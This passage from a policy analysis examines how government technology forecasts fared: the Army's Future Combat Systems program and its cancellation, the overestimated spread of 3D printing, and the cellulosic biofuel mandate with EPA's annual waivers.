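In September 2001 Army leaders proposed making that decision in 2003 instead, so that the first units would be ready by 2010, the date Shinseki wanted. That November, when planning for the new schedule was already under way, the Army's chief scientist presented an assessment of whether the technology could meet it.

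RAND notes that an earlier target date gives technology less time to mature but lowers the risk that the world will change and nobody will need the result. The Army brought the date forward by about 15 years but kept the requirements it had written for 2025, so it took on more technical risk without rethinking what it would need by the earlier date.

The Army also rushed the requirements. Between March and July 2002, a team wrote a 172-page draft containing more than 550 of them. The team relied on DARPA to check that they were technically feasible, a job DARPA was not set up to do, and most of the analysis came after the Army had committed itself. Slides for the Army's vice chief of staff in 2009 described the program as having "rushed to failure".

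At the same time, the Army was buying the Stryker, a much less ambitious vehicle, as a stopgap. The Army chose an existing Canadian design in November 2000 and had a Stryker brigade in Iraq by late 2003. The Stryker lacked the network planned for Future Combat Systems, but the comparison suggests that the Army could move quickly when it did not need to invent new technology.

### Concurrency, step by step

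Without concurrency, engineers finish each step before anyone pays for the next. They prove the technologies, settle on a preliminary design that those technologies can support, complete the detailed design, build and test prototypes, and then start production. In FCS the steps overlapped for years:

1. In May 2003 the Army began designing the brigade with 42 of its 52 critical technologies below level 6. Engineers had to guess the weight, size and power needs of parts that did not exist yet.
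2. The requirements kept changing. Engineers designed, and in some cases built, equipment before they knew exactly what it had to do, then went back and altered it.
3. The review of the preliminary design for the whole system, which normally comes near the start of development, slipped to May 2009. By then the Army had spent about 60% of its development money, and the part that usually costs most, detailed design and prototypes, still lay ahead.
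4. In February 2010 the Army would ask Congress for money for the main production facilities. The detailed design review would follow in 2011 and the first large test of the network in 2012.
5. The Army would decide on production in 2013 and have its first battalion ready in 2015. Its officials thought the radios and the wider network might not fully meet the program's needs until 2017 or 2018.

If the armor had turned out to be two tons too heavy in 2012, the engineers might have needed a stronger suspension and a bigger engine, and the Army would have had to rework prototypes and factory tooling it had already paid for. The Army planned to have invested more than $50 billion by the 2013 decision, and few officials would have found it easy to stop. GAO found that in other weapons programs that began with immature technology, development costs rose by an average of 34.9%, compared with 4.8%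 in programs that began with mature technology.

Congress also added concurrency by requiring the Army to field one of the eight vehicles, a self-propelled cannon, by 2010, about five years ahead of the others. The Army planned to build 18 early cannons that would not meet its minimum requirements and would serve only for training. GAO worried that keeping the cannon's production line busy would become an argument against any later delay to the other vehicles.

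GAO wrote that the gaps in 2009 were not necessarily avoidable and reflected how immature the program was. That is fair to the engineers, since six years is not long for a project of this size. The original 2003 schedule, which set the production decision for February 2008, is harder to defend.

### Boeing as lead systems integrator

The Army did not think it had enough engineers to manage all this, so in March 2002 it chose Boeing, working with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), as "lead systems integrator". Boeing helped define the requirements, selected the main subcontractors, subject to the Army's approval, and took responsibility for making the parts work together. It also supplied two of the software systems.

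RAND considers the Army's arrangement with Boeing reasonable in principle. Boeing attracted talented people and ran competitions for subcontracts quickly. But the Army had too few technical experts of its own to judge the results, and the two sides came to distrust each other. The supposedly independent review teams included many people who had worked on the program, so an official who doubted the schedule had few outsiders to ask for a second opinion.

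The contract also contributed to the program's problems. Boeing earned incentive fees largely for completing program events, such as reviews, rather than for equipment that performed well. The Pentagon's acquisition chief later found that industry could collect most of these fees before showing that the combined system worked. Because Army staff shared in the decisions, Boeing could point to the government's role when a part fell short.

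### The forecasts and the record

The table compares the program's position in 2003 with the last figures before cancellation. Its data come from the March 2009 audit, GAO's March 2010 follow-up, and the schedules in RAND's history.

| Measure | At the start, 2003 | Latest before cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical technologies at level 6 or above | 10 of 52 | 40 of 44 |
| Year when all would reach level 6 | 2006 | 2009 |
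| Lines of software | 34 million | More than 114 million |
| Development cost (2009 dollars) | $20.9 billion | $29.0 billion |
| Total cost (2009 dollars) | $89.8 billion | $159.3 billion |
| Preliminary design review of the whole system | December 2004 | May 2009 |
| First battalion ready | December 2010 | August 2015 |

The readiness figures are the most favorable evidence for the program, but they overstate its progress. The Army removed eight technologies from the list over time. Thirteen of the 2009 ratings still awaited independent confirmation, and earlier reviewers had sometimes lowered the Army's scores. The number of technologies at level 6 or above fell from 35 of 46 in August 2006 to 32 of 44 a year later. Only three had reached level 7, the standard GAO recommends for starting development. RAND adds that readiness levels rate each technology separately and may not show whether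 the technologies work together, which was the purpose of FCS.

The program's main schedule put the first battalion seven years and seven months away in May 2003 and seven years and eight months away in December 2007, after four and a half years of work.

The program office attributed 90 to 95% of the large cost increase in 2005 to changes the Army had made, chiefly restoring systems it had postponed in 2003 to save money. Those changes explain much of the increase, but outside estimates had been higher from the start. In April 2003 the Pentagon's independent cost group estimated development at $24.8 billion, in 2003 dollars, when the program office was about to commit to $18.1 billion. By 2006 the office's estimate was $26.4 billion, and the independent group's had risen to between $32 billion and $44 billion. The program changed between 2003 and 2006, so the later figures don't strictly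 confirm the first outside estimate, but it was still a better guide than the official one.

In 2007 the Army reduced the number of systems from 18 to 14, but the estimated total cost fell by only about 6%, from $120.2 billion to $113.2 billion in 2003 dollars. Equipping one FCS brigade would have cost about $8 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing heavy brigade.

Estimates of actual spending also differ. RAND puts it at around $14 billion by the time of cancellation, and GAO at about $18 billion.

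### The review Congress ordered

In 2006 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to review the program within 120 days of the preliminary design review and decide whether to continue, restructure or end it. GAO had recommended such a "go/no-go" review that March. The law listed questions the defense secretary had to answer, and a 2008 amendment brought the number to ten. They included whether every critical technology had reached level 6, whether demonstrations rather than simulations had shown that the concept worked, and how well crews would survive if the network failed. From fiscal year 2009 the law also barred most spending on production until the Pentagon reported its answers, with exceptions for the cannon and for equipment going to existing units.

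These were good questions, and the Army could not have answered all of them well. GAO found in March 2009 that nobody had attempted anything close to a demonstration of the "quality of firsts", and that nobody would before the review. The Pentagon's own criteria mostly counted items such as prototypes delivered and software builds completed, and none of them tested whether the concept as a whole would work.

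The Pentagon had scheduled the review for July 30, 2009, but on April 6 Gates recommended canceling the vehicles and starting over with a fresh look at the requirements. He said that significant questions about their design remained unanswered, and that vehicles relying on information to compensate for thin armor did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected to the fees in the contract and to the plan's lack of a role for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. GAO called his decision a preemptive "no-go". Because he acted before the review, there is no way to know whether it would have stopped the program or produced a fourth version of it.

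A Pentagon memorandum of June 23 formally cancelled FCS, ended work on the vehicles, and told the Army to split the remaining projects into separate programs and move away from the lead systems integrator. It kept smaller items for seven infantry brigades: a missile launcher, two kinds of ground sensor, a small drone, a small robot, and a kit of radios and computers to connect them.

### How much the war explains

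Many of the program's troubles came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2004 Schoomaker restructured it so that units in combat would get some of the equipment early, which took up engineers' time and confused the program's goals. Congress cut its funding in each of the next few years. When the Army reduced the program in January 2007, its acquisition chief, Claude Bolton, wrote that the cuts were "strictly budget driven" and did not reflect poor work by the contractors. Two of Gates's four reasons for the cancellation were about those wars. On this view, the Army had designed a sensible force for one kind of war and then had to fight another. RAND partly agrees, judging that the Army's intent was largely correct.

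The weight problem predated the insurgency in Iraq. Transport engineers warned about it in 2002 and early 2003, whereas RAND's interviewees were looking back on a failure, when it is easy to blame haste. RAND concludes that the two capabilities the concept most needed, transport by C-130 and a live picture of the battlefield, had the weakest technical support. Without them, there was little case for thin armor. Even in peacetime, FCS would have had an overweight vehicle, an untested network and costs that had grown by more than three quarters.

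The Army had also predicted that better information could replace heavy armor in any kind of conflict, which proved wrong at least in Iraq and Afghanistan. Sensors often miss a bomb buried in a road, and interceptors have nothing to shoot down, so the armor has to stop the blast. RAND writes that the two wars showed that no achievable level of tactical intelligence could replace physical protection. An Army task force that reexamined the concept after the cancellation also decided that trading heavy armor for better information was a bad choice for the way the Army now had to fight.

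Either problem alone would probably have made the vehicles fail. A vehicle that met every requirement would still have been a poor choice for roads full of bombs, and one designed for those roads would have been too heavy to fly in a C-130.

The equipment that survived the cancellation is better evidence of why the program failed, because infantry units at war wanted its drones, robots and sensors and the Pentagon was eager to send them. In December 2009 the Pentagon approved initial production for one brigade while acknowledging that the equipment was immature and unreliable. RAND reports that only a few of the items were still in development by 2012. Wartime demand was not enough to save the others, which suggests that technical problems mattered more than the Army's budget explanation implies.

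Some of the work lasted. The Army had set up a brigade at Fort Bliss, Texas, to try out the new equipment, and RAND credits that brigade with shaping how the Army tests whether systems work together. RAND also thinks the Army was right to plan for a whole brigade instead of buying each vehicle separately, although it suggests starting with a smaller unit. These gains are real but modest for a program that cost $14 billion or more.

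### The vehicles since then

The Army began planning a replacement, the Ground Combat Vehicle, within months of the cancellation. It promised to use mature technology and competing prototypes, and expected the first production vehicles in late 2017, but it cancelled the program in 2014 as budgets tightened. In 2023 it chose two companies to build prototypes of the XM30, another planned successor to the Bradley infantry carrier, but no XM30 has reached combat units. In 2026 the Army still relies on upgraded versions of the Abrams and the Bradley, both of which entered service in the early 1980s.

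## Additive manufacturing: a working technology whose spread was overestimated

Unlike the technologies that Strategic Computing and Future Combat Systems depended on, additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, already worked when the US government took it up in 2012. Engineers had used it for prototypes since the 1980s, and Boeing was putting printed parts in aircraft. A printer builds an object from a digital design by adding thin layers of material, so it needs neither a mold nor a solid block to cut down. The technology has improved since 2012, but it has taken over much less of manufacturing than many politicians, consultants and military officers expected.

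### How printing works and what it costs

The usual way to print strong metal parts is laser powder bed fusion. A blade spreads a thin layer of metal powder over a plate, and a laser melts the powder wherever the part should be solid. The plate then drops by one layer's thickness, and the blade spreads more powder. *Simulation-Driven Build Strategies and Sustainability Analysis of CNC Machining* (2026) describes an aluminum aircraft bracket that took 3,551 layers, each 0.04 mm thick. After printing, workers remove the struts that held the part in place, heat the part to relieve internal stress, and often machine the surfaces that must fit against other parts. Plastic printers also work in layers. Some push melted plastic through a nozzle, some fuse nylon powder with a laser, and some harden liquid resin with light.

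Printing is slow. The bracket's makers printed three at a time in just under 42 hours, or about 14 hours each. At that rate, 10,000 brackets would keep 16 printers running day and night for a year. Larger machines with several lasers work faster, but they cost more.

Machine time is usually the largest cost. NIST, the federal measurement laboratory, reviewed the cost studies in 2014. In one set of estimates for a stainless steel part, the machine accounted for about 63% of the cost on average, the powder for 18% and finishing for 8%. Tripling the printing speed only reduced the machine's share from 74% to 47%.

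That breakdown has no line for inspection or for qualification, the process of proving that a part made on a given machine with given settings will always meet its requirements. A bracket cut from aluminum plate is made of metal that the supplier has already tested. A printer makes the metal and the shape together, so a small change in the powder or the laser can leave a weak spot inside. *Achieving an Additive Manufacturing Breakthrough*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that results vary between machines and between facilities even when engineers understand the material well. A company that has qualified a part on one printer may therefore have to repeat much of the testing on the next. Few printers had sensors that could detect and correct errors during a build.

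### Ten parts or ten thousand

Atzeni and Salmi's 2012 paper *Economics of additive manufacturing for end-usable metal parts* compared printing with die-casting, which forces molten metal into a steel mold, for the landing gear of a one-fifth scale model of a small Piaggio aircraft. According to the figures NIST reproduces, the mold costs €21,000 and each casting adds €21.29, so the average cost per part in a run of N is 21.29 + 21,000/N euros. The printed version needs no mold but costs €526.31 per part, of which €472.50 is machine time.

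| Parts made | Casting, per part | Printing, per part | Casting, whole run | Printing, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €2,121 | €526 | €21,213 | €5,263 |
| 42 | €521 | €526 | €21,894 | €22,105 |
| 10,000 | €23 | €526 | €233,900 | €5,263,100 |

Printing a gear costs a quarter as much as casting it in a run of 10 and more than 22 times as much in a run of 10,000. Cheaper printers alone would not make printing competitive in the larger run. Even if machine time were free, each printed gear would cost about €54 for powder, preparation and finishing, more than twice the price of a cast gear at that volume.

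The break-even point depends heavily on the part. For a small plastic lamp holder, NIST reports that printing was cheaper than injection molding for runs of up to 73,000 or 87,000 parts, depending on the printer. Machining needs no mold, so its comparison with printing depends more on wasted material. The 2026 bracket cost €1,019 to machine, because 86% of the aluminum block ended up as scrap. It cost €930 to print one at a time and €497 to print three at a time. However, the printed bracket was a lighter redesign, and one of the study's authors works for a company called 3D-Components.

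None of these comparisons includes the cost of qualification, a fixed cost that could cancel what printing saves on short runs by not needing a mold. Suppose that qualifying the printed landing gear costs Q euros more than qualifying the cast one. Printing is then cheaper only if N is less than (21,000 − Q)/505, where 505 is the difference in cost per part, excluding the mold. With invented values of Q as examples, printing is cheaper for up to 41 parts if Q is zero, up to 21 if Q is €10,000, and only for a single part if Q is €20,000. If Q is above €21,000, printing is never cheaper.

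### The politics and the market

In March 2012 President Obama announced a plan to spend $1 billion on a network of up to 15 manufacturing institutes, according to NIST. That August the White House launched the first, the National Additive Manufacturing Innovation Institute in Youngstown, Ohio, later renamed America Makes. It received an initial $30 million in federal money, and the winning group of companies, universities and colleges added $40 million. In his February 2013 State of the Union speech, Obama said that 3D printing "has the potential to revolutionize the way we make almost everything".

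Nobody can score that claim, because it has no date or measure of success. The institute had a narrower aim, which Wohlers Associates' *America Makes Two Years Later* describes as moving promising methods across the "valley of death", from readiness level 4 to level 7. The institute had nearly 110 member organizations after two years, and DoD ManTech's *America Makes* reports 240 by September 2021. Membership shows interest but not how much anyone printed.

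In January 2014, McKinsey Quarterly's *3-D printing takes shape* described a "tipping point" and estimated an economic impact of up to $550 billion a year by 2025. ASTM International (2026), a standards body that publishes the industry's main annual survey, puts worldwide revenue in 2025 at $24.2 billion. Economic impact can include savings and benefits to customers as well as sales, but to reach $550 billion, each dollar of sales would have had to produce roughly $23 of impact, which seems very unlikely. A rival revenue estimate by AM Research, reported in Australian Manufacturing's *Manufacturing-led AM market reaches $16B in 2025*, is only $16.0 billion.

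Some plain sales forecasts did much better. *3D Printing* (Diana, 2014) reports that Goldman Sachs expected a market of $10.8 billion by 2021. The market passed that early, reaching $11.87 billion in 2019 according to CSIS. Growth then slowed from more than 20% a year before the pandemic to 10.9% in 2025. If it had stayed at 20% after 2019, revenue in 2025 would have been about $35 billion.

Fast early growth misled people partly because it contains almost no information about where growth will stop. Forecasters often assume that a new technology spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The formula that NIST used is

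p(t) = η / (1 + e^(α − βt))

where p(t) is the share of the market that the technology has won by year t, η is the ceiling, β sets the speed and α sets the date. In the early years the exponential term is much larger than 1, so p(t) is roughly η × e^(βt − α), which is ordinary exponential growth. A high ceiling with a late date then gives the same curve as a low ceiling with an early one.

NIST fitted this formula to estimated US printer sales from 1988 to 2011, trying ceilings from 0.15% to 100% of the relevant manufacturing industries. Every version fitted about equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation the curve explains) between 0.948 and 0.950. The lowest ceiling implied a $3.1 billion market that would reach half that size by 2018, and the highest implied a $2.06 trillion market that would reach half that size by 2042. World revenue suggests that the lowest ceiling was too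 low, but the data available in 2011 could not have shown this.

NIST thought a ceiling of 5 to 35% was more likely. On that assumption, American shipments would reach $50 billion a year between 2029 and 2031, though NIST urged caution about the result. At its 2025 growth rate, the whole world market would not reach $50 billion until about 2032.

Investors who bought shares in printer companies did worse than the industry. Shares in 3D Systems peaked above $90 in January 2014 and had lost about 90% of their value by the end of 2015. Desktop Metal went public in 2020 at a valuation of around $2.5 billion and filed for bankruptcy in July 2025. Many customers now pay for printed parts without buying a printer. ASTM International reports that printing services grew 15.5% in 2025 and made up 48% of industry revenue, while sales and servicing of machines grew 3.6%.

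### Soldiers, guns and bombs

*The Future of Additive Manufacturing in the US Military* (Bell, Fallat and colleagues, 2017), a study by four officers at the Air Force's staff college, predicted that 3D printing "will transform global operations", but only if the Pentagon made serious changes to its purchasing rules. Its target year was 2035, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

Progress is also hard to measure, because for years the Pentagon did not know how much it was printing. In 2015 GAO's *Defense Additive Manufacturing* recommended that one office track the department's printing projects, spending and results, and the department agreed. Ten years later, Borrego (2025), in *The Additive Manufacturing Mirage in Defense*, still found little public evidence of printed parts in sustained production and judged that many success stories were trials or one-off demonstrations. Borrego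 is a senior vice president at Machina Labs, a manufacturing company, and declares a commercial interest.

The Navy's own account is more positive. Tyer (2026), writing for a Navy public affairs office in *Navy Expands 3D Printing to Frontline Fleet Operations in 2025*, reports that printing reduced waiting times for parts by 70%. The trade site All3DP lists examples such as a valve manifold for an aircraft carrier and a bracket for a Coast Guard cutter's bow thruster. These repairs are useful, especially when a replacement part would take months to arrive, but they are far from transforming global operations.

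Others worried that printing would spread weapons. In 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design for a mostly plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable printer could make. McKinsey Quarterly mentioned such designs in 2014 as a source of ethical and regulatory dilemmas. The concern had substance, as rebels in Myanmar have fought with printed carbines since the 2021 coup.

There is less evidence so far for the warning about nuclear weapons. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe argued in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that the technology could make it easier for countries to build nuclear weapons and harder for others to notice. No country has joined the nuclear powers since North Korea's first test in 2006. This does not refute the warning, which was about the longer term, and a secret program might leave few public traces. But the hardest step in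 building a bomb is usually obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which a printer cannot make. A printer might help make parts for enrichment centrifuges, but their rotors spin faster than the speed of sound, and a hidden flaw that a bracket could survive would destroy a rotor. A country trying to build a bomb this way would have the same quality problem as Boeing, with less engineering expertise to solve it.

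### From printable to printed

Forecasters of the 2010s were broadly right about what printers would be able to make. McKinsey Quarterly said printing would suit parts with low volumes, expensive tooling, a lot of assembly work or a lot of scrap, which still describes the market fairly well. In a 2006 paper that NIST summarizes, Jeff Allen estimated that printing an aircraft engine part already paid off if machining it would use about 12 kg of metal per kilogram of finished part, and that better printers would lower this threshold to about 3 kg. The 2026 bracket was cheaper to print at a ratio of 7. This is consistent with Allen's forecast, though the comparison is loose because the bracket was aluminum and his example was titanium.

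Forecasters overestimated adoption because they assumed that people would print whatever parts a printer could make. Suppose a repair depot stocks 1,000 kinds of metal part and a printer can make 400 of them. Printing is cheap enough for only 80 of those, mostly parts that the depot buys a few at a time. The depot has the drawings and the legal right to copy 40 of the 80, and only 15 of those are worth the cost of qualification. Someone who correctly forecast that printers could make 40% of the kinds of part in stock, and assumed the depot would print all of them, would overestimate the number it prints by a factor of almost 27.

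These obstacles are real, though the numbers are invented. The landing gear shows how unit cost limits long production runs. Bell and colleagues name contracts and intellectual property rights among the main obstacles for the military, because the manufacturer may own the design of a part the Army wants to copy.

Qualification also lacked basic tools. A study for NIST, based on nearly 60 interviews, found that missing test methods and reference data were holding back adoption, and estimated that supplying them would save American manufacturers $4.1 billion a year. The problem has lasted, and the National Academies' *Methods for Enhancing Additive Manufacturing Qualification and Certification for Defense Applications* (2025) records a workshop on it.

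Printing was expected to be most useful in supply chains. Instead of keeping warehouses full of spares, an airline or an air force would print each one where it was needed. NIST describes a study of this idea for air ducts on the F/A-18 Super Hornet, a fighter that already used printed ducts. Printing the spares in one central place would cost about $1.0 million a year, compared with $1.8 million for printing them near the users. Local printing would save on storage and shipping, but the extra machines and staff would cost more than the savings. The study predicted that this would change if printers became cheaper and more automated.

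Low adoption also kept costs high. NIST expected more printing to make powder cheaper and cheaper powder to bring more printing. But until sales grow, powder suppliers have less reason to expand. CSIS describes a similar cycle in investment, where it is hard to raise money to qualify a new process when there is little demand for parts made with it.

McKinsey Quarterly warned in 2014 that not every component would be suitable for printing. It also reported that the printing of finished products was growing 60% a year, and readers could easily remember the growth rate and forget the warning. That rate could not have lasted very long, because it would have made the activity about 110 times larger in ten years.

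### Where printing did spread

Printing has spread fastest where one of the obstacles is missing, most clearly in hearing aids. CSIS reports that nearly all the major manufacturers print them, because each has to fit one person's ear. N in the landing gear formula is therefore always 1, and a mold never pays for itself. The same is true in orthodontics, where Align Technology uses printing to make devices that fit each patient's teeth.

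Aircraft builders accept the cost of qualification because a lighter part saves fuel for decades. The 2026 bracket study estimates that replacing 500 machined brackets on an Airbus A320 would save 776,640 liters of fuel over the aircraft's life, or about 1,550 liters per bracket. At an illustrative €0.60 per liter, the fuel saved by each bracket is worth roughly €930, about what it costs to print the bracket on its own. General Electric had reached serial production by 2021, having made 100,000 printed fuel nozzle tips for jet engines. *Metal Additive Manufacturing* considers production and use together in this way, and argues that printed metal parts can compete on cost beyond low volumes.

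In wartime Ukraine, by contrast, workshops print frames, mounts and munition parts for small drones. Printing suits these parts because a drone that will probably fly only a few times needs little qualification, and designs change too quickly for molds to be worth making.

The rocket company Relativity Space set out to print nearly a whole rocket. Its first, about 85% printed by mass, reached space in 2023. According to Borrego, cracks appeared in printed components, and large thin-walled domes were very hard to print without defects. The company went back to conventional methods for much of its next rocket.

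### Late, or smaller than expected

Some people still expect a breakthrough. CSIS wrote that many practitioners thought one was close, and defined a breakthrough as use throughout the economy and sales in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Bell and colleagues estimated that major manufacturing technologies take 20 to 50 years to have their full effect. Counting from Hull's 1986 patent, the 50 years end in 2036.

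The Pentagon appears to share this view. Its 2021 strategy treated printing as a core capability, and Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists a department-wide instruction and a series of policies from the services, including an Army directive on who may certify parts made by advanced methods. Those rules address obstacles that the earlier forecasts left out. According to Borrego, the department allocated about $800 million to additive manufacturing in fiscal year 2024, up 166% in one year, and requested $3.3 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure covers projects that involve printing, so it probably includes a good deal of other spending. The trade site 3Dnatives (2026) reports that defense is now the industry's largest source of revenue.

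There are good reasons for some of this spending. The military keeps equipment for decades, often after the original supplier has closed, and it needs small numbers of odd parts quickly. Mobility Engineering's *Meeting the Demands of Defense Production and Sustainment Through Additive Manufacturing* describes a repair in which the alternative to a printed part was a new pump that would have cost more than $300,000 and taken weeks or months to arrive. Even an expensive printed part can cost less than keeping a ship in port.

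World additive manufacturing revenue would pass $100 billion in about 2039 at the 2025 growth rate, or in about 2033 at the pre-pandemic rate of 20%. CSIS's breakthrough would take even longer. The evidence so far suggests that the technology is becoming standard for certain parts but will remain a small share of manufacturing for at least another decade. A large fall in the cost of qualification could change that by making printing worthwhile for many short production runs that are too expensive to approve today.

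### Was the federal stake a bad bet?

Founding America Makes was probably a good bet, or at least a cheap one. The initial $30 million was about 3% of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing and about 0.2% of the lower estimate for Future Combat Systems. The money went to a broad group of members with no single product and no deadline, which made the program closer to technology push than to demand pull. No foundry had to close on the assumption that printers would replace it, and the government would have lost very little if printing had stalled completely.

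The institute also worked on the right problem. It tried to move methods from the laboratory to realistic conditions, the step that was holding printing back. If better test methods could save manufacturers anything like $4.1 billion a year, America Makes needed to bring that saving forward by only a few days to cover its first award. But nobody has shown that it did. Companies such as General Electric and Boeing were already investing heavily, and the industry might have grown almost as fast without a federal institute. GAO later found that some institutes in the wider network faced long and unpredictable federal reviews of new projects and members, which could have reduced the benefit.

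The rhetoric overestimated the technology's spread more than the budget did. A president who says that a technology may change how we make almost everything is describing its capability, but listeners are likely to hear a prediction about factories and jobs. The $30 million budget did not depend on that prediction coming true.

The Pentagon's 2026 request for additive manufacturing is 110 times the size of the 2012 award, and the spending will pay off only if the services use printed parts regularly. The Pentagon could show whether it is paying off by publishing how many kinds of printed part it has qualified, how many of each it installs in a year, and what the alternatives would have cost.

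## The cellulosic biofuel mandate: a technology forecast written into law

In December 2007 Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which required the country's transport fuel to contain a set amount of cellulosic biofuel each year, rising to 16 billion gallons in 2022. Cellulosic biofuel comes from the tough parts of plants, such as corn stalks, grass and wood, and in 2007 nobody made it on a commercial scale. This forecast had a number for every year, unlike President Obama's remark about 3D printing, which had no date or number. In 2022 the country produced about 670 million gallons, roughly 4% of the volume in the act, and nearly all of that was gas from landfills and similar sources.

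### Why stalks are harder than kernels

Most American ethanol comes from corn kernels. Enzymes easily break the kernels' starch into sugar, which yeast turns into ethanol. Corn stalks also contain plenty of sugar, but it is bound in cellulose and hemicellulose, long chains in the plant's cell walls. Lignin encloses these chains and makes them hard to reach, according to GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2016).

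The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015) describes three steps for making ethanol from this material. Pretreatment weakens the cell walls, hydrolysis uses acid or enzymes to cut the chains into separate sugars, and fermentation uses yeast to turn the sugars into ethanol. Harsher pretreatment exposes more cellulose but creates by-products that poison the yeast. Ordinary yeast also cannot ferment xylose, one of the main sugars in hemicellulose.

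Scale adds problems. A chemist can work with a few pounds of clean, dry stalks, but a commercial plant needs hundreds of tons a day. Farmers harvest the stalks over a few weeks in autumn, so the plant has to store them for the rest of the year. The bales vary in moisture and carry soil that wears out machinery. According to GAO, a process has to work in a pilot plant and then in a larger demonstration plant before anyone can design a commercial one, which must run continuously and make money.

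The Department of Energy's bioenergy office spent years on cellulosic ethanol, met its main goals for reducing production costs, and moved on to other fuels in 2012. That year American producers registered only about 22,000 gallons of cellulosic fuel. Most of it came from one company, Blue Sugars, whose ethanol did not count toward the mandate because the company exported it to Brazil.

### How Congress chose the volumes

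A 2005 law had required 250 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year from 2013. The 2007 act required that amount in 2011 and a billion gallons in 2013. To meet the 2007 targets, production would have had to grow from 100 million gallons in 2010 by an average of 53% a year for 12 years.

The Congressional Research Service found little analysis of how Congress arrived at these figures. Supporters could point to a 2005 federal study which found that the country could supply a billion tons of plant material a year. They also argued that the conversion technology was close to being commercially proven, and some assumed that the government would provide substantial funding. A biotechnology trade group predicted that advances in the field would make the volumes achievable. Others doubted the schedule at the time. The 2005 study covered the supply of raw material, but the main problem was having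 enough working refineries to turn it into 16 billion gallons of fuel.

Congress also relied on a second forecast, about oil imports. The country imported much of its crude oil in 2007, and people expected this to continue indefinitely, according to the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the program (EPA, 2025). They did not foresee the boom in American oil from shale and similar rock. Net oil imports then fell substantially, which weakened one of the main reasons for the mandate, although the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions remained.

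### The yearly correction

Congress expected that production might fall short, so it required EPA to check the volumes every year. From 2010 to 2022 the procedure was:

1. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, estimated how much cellulosic biofuel companies would produce in the following year.
2. By November 30 EPA had to make its own projection, "based on" the EIA estimate.
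3. If the projection was lower than the volume in the act, EPA had to waive the difference, reducing the requirement to the projected volume. It could also reduce the requirements for wider categories of renewable fuel.
4. EPA turned the requirement into a percentage of gasoline and diesel sales, which told each refiner and importer how much it owed.
5. Refiners met their share with credits. Each gallon of biofuel came with a credit, which a refiner could obtain with the fuel or buy from another company. Whenever EPA used the waiver, it also had to sell "waiver credits", which refiners could submit instead. They could not trade these or save them for another year.

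For 2012 the act required 500 million gallons, and EPA reduced this to 10.45 million. A refiner with 1% of the country's fuel sales therefore owed 104,500 gallons instead of 5 million. Waiver credits cost $0.78 each that year, so the refiner could have covered its share for about $81,500.

The act set the price of a waiver credit at the amount by which $3.00 exceeded the wholesale price of a gallon of gasoline, with a minimum of $0.25. The $3.00 and $0.25 figures were adjusted for inflation. The credit's price rose when gasoline prices fell, which gave producers some protection against a fall in oil prices. The credit also limited how much extra a refiner would pay for real cellulosic fuel, though the fuel, unlike the credit, also counted towards the wider categories.

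The table gives volumes in millions of gallons, adjusted for the energy in each fuel. The volumes in the act and most of the volumes EPA set come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026). The production figures come from EPA's credit records, some of them as reported in the 2015 briefing, by GAO, and in a tabulation by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group.

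| Year | Volume in the act | Volume EPA set | Volume produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0, later rescinded | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, later cut to zero | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 6.0, later cut to 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 142 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | About 510 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | About 670 |

The close match in several later years is not a sign of good forecasting, because EPA set some of those volumes after most or all of the year had passed. It set the 2014 and 2015 volumes in November 2015, and the 2020 volume in the table dates from 2022.

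The act also contained a slower correction. From 2016, EPA had to revise the volumes for all remaining years if it had waived at least half of a volume in one year, or a fifth in two consecutive years. The cellulosic waivers far exceeded that threshold, but EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2022) did not revise the 2022 volume until July of that year, six months before the schedule ended.

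### When landfill gas became cellulosic

Production rose suddenly in 2014 because EPA changed what counted as cellulosic biofuel. Landfills hold paper, wood and yard waste, which give off methane as they rot. In July, EPA ruled that vehicle fuel made from this gas, or from similar gas at sewage works and farms, could earn cellulosic credits (EPA 2014). The American Petroleum Institute's tabulation shows 5,404 credits in July and 3.5 million in August. Fuel from these sources earned 32.6 million of the year's 33.4 million credits.

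In 2015, the United States produced about 140 million gallons of this gas, measured by energy content, and about 2 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol, according to GAO. In 2017, refiners used about 10 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol to comply with the mandate, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The act called for 5.5 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel that year.

Counting the gas as cellulosic biofuel was defensible, because the act defined the fuel by its source and emissions and did not require a particular process. Some of it was also new vehicle fuel. A producer told GAO that the credits made it worthwhile to purify landfill gas for vehicles when the gas could otherwise have generated electricity. But EPA acknowledged in 2014 that companies were already making significant volumes of vehicle fuel from biogas, and that in many cases the same fuel would now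 qualify as cellulosic. Most of the volume in the table from 2014 onwards therefore comes from a different industry from the one Congress had in mind.

### *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA*

EPA's early projections were far below the volumes in the act but still too high. Its projection for 2011 was 6.6 million gallons, before adjusting for energy content, and producers made none. For 2012 it projected 8.65 million, while EIA expected 6.9 million. EIA assumed any commercial plant would run at 25% of capacity in its first year, which is a crude form of reference-class forecasting. EPA relied more on the plant owners' expected start-up dates.

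EPA also said that accuracy was not its only aim. It argued that Congress had not specified how certain a projection had to be, and that a low requirement could depress the market while a higher one would encourage production. It therefore meant to balance the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". The oil industry's trade group sued.

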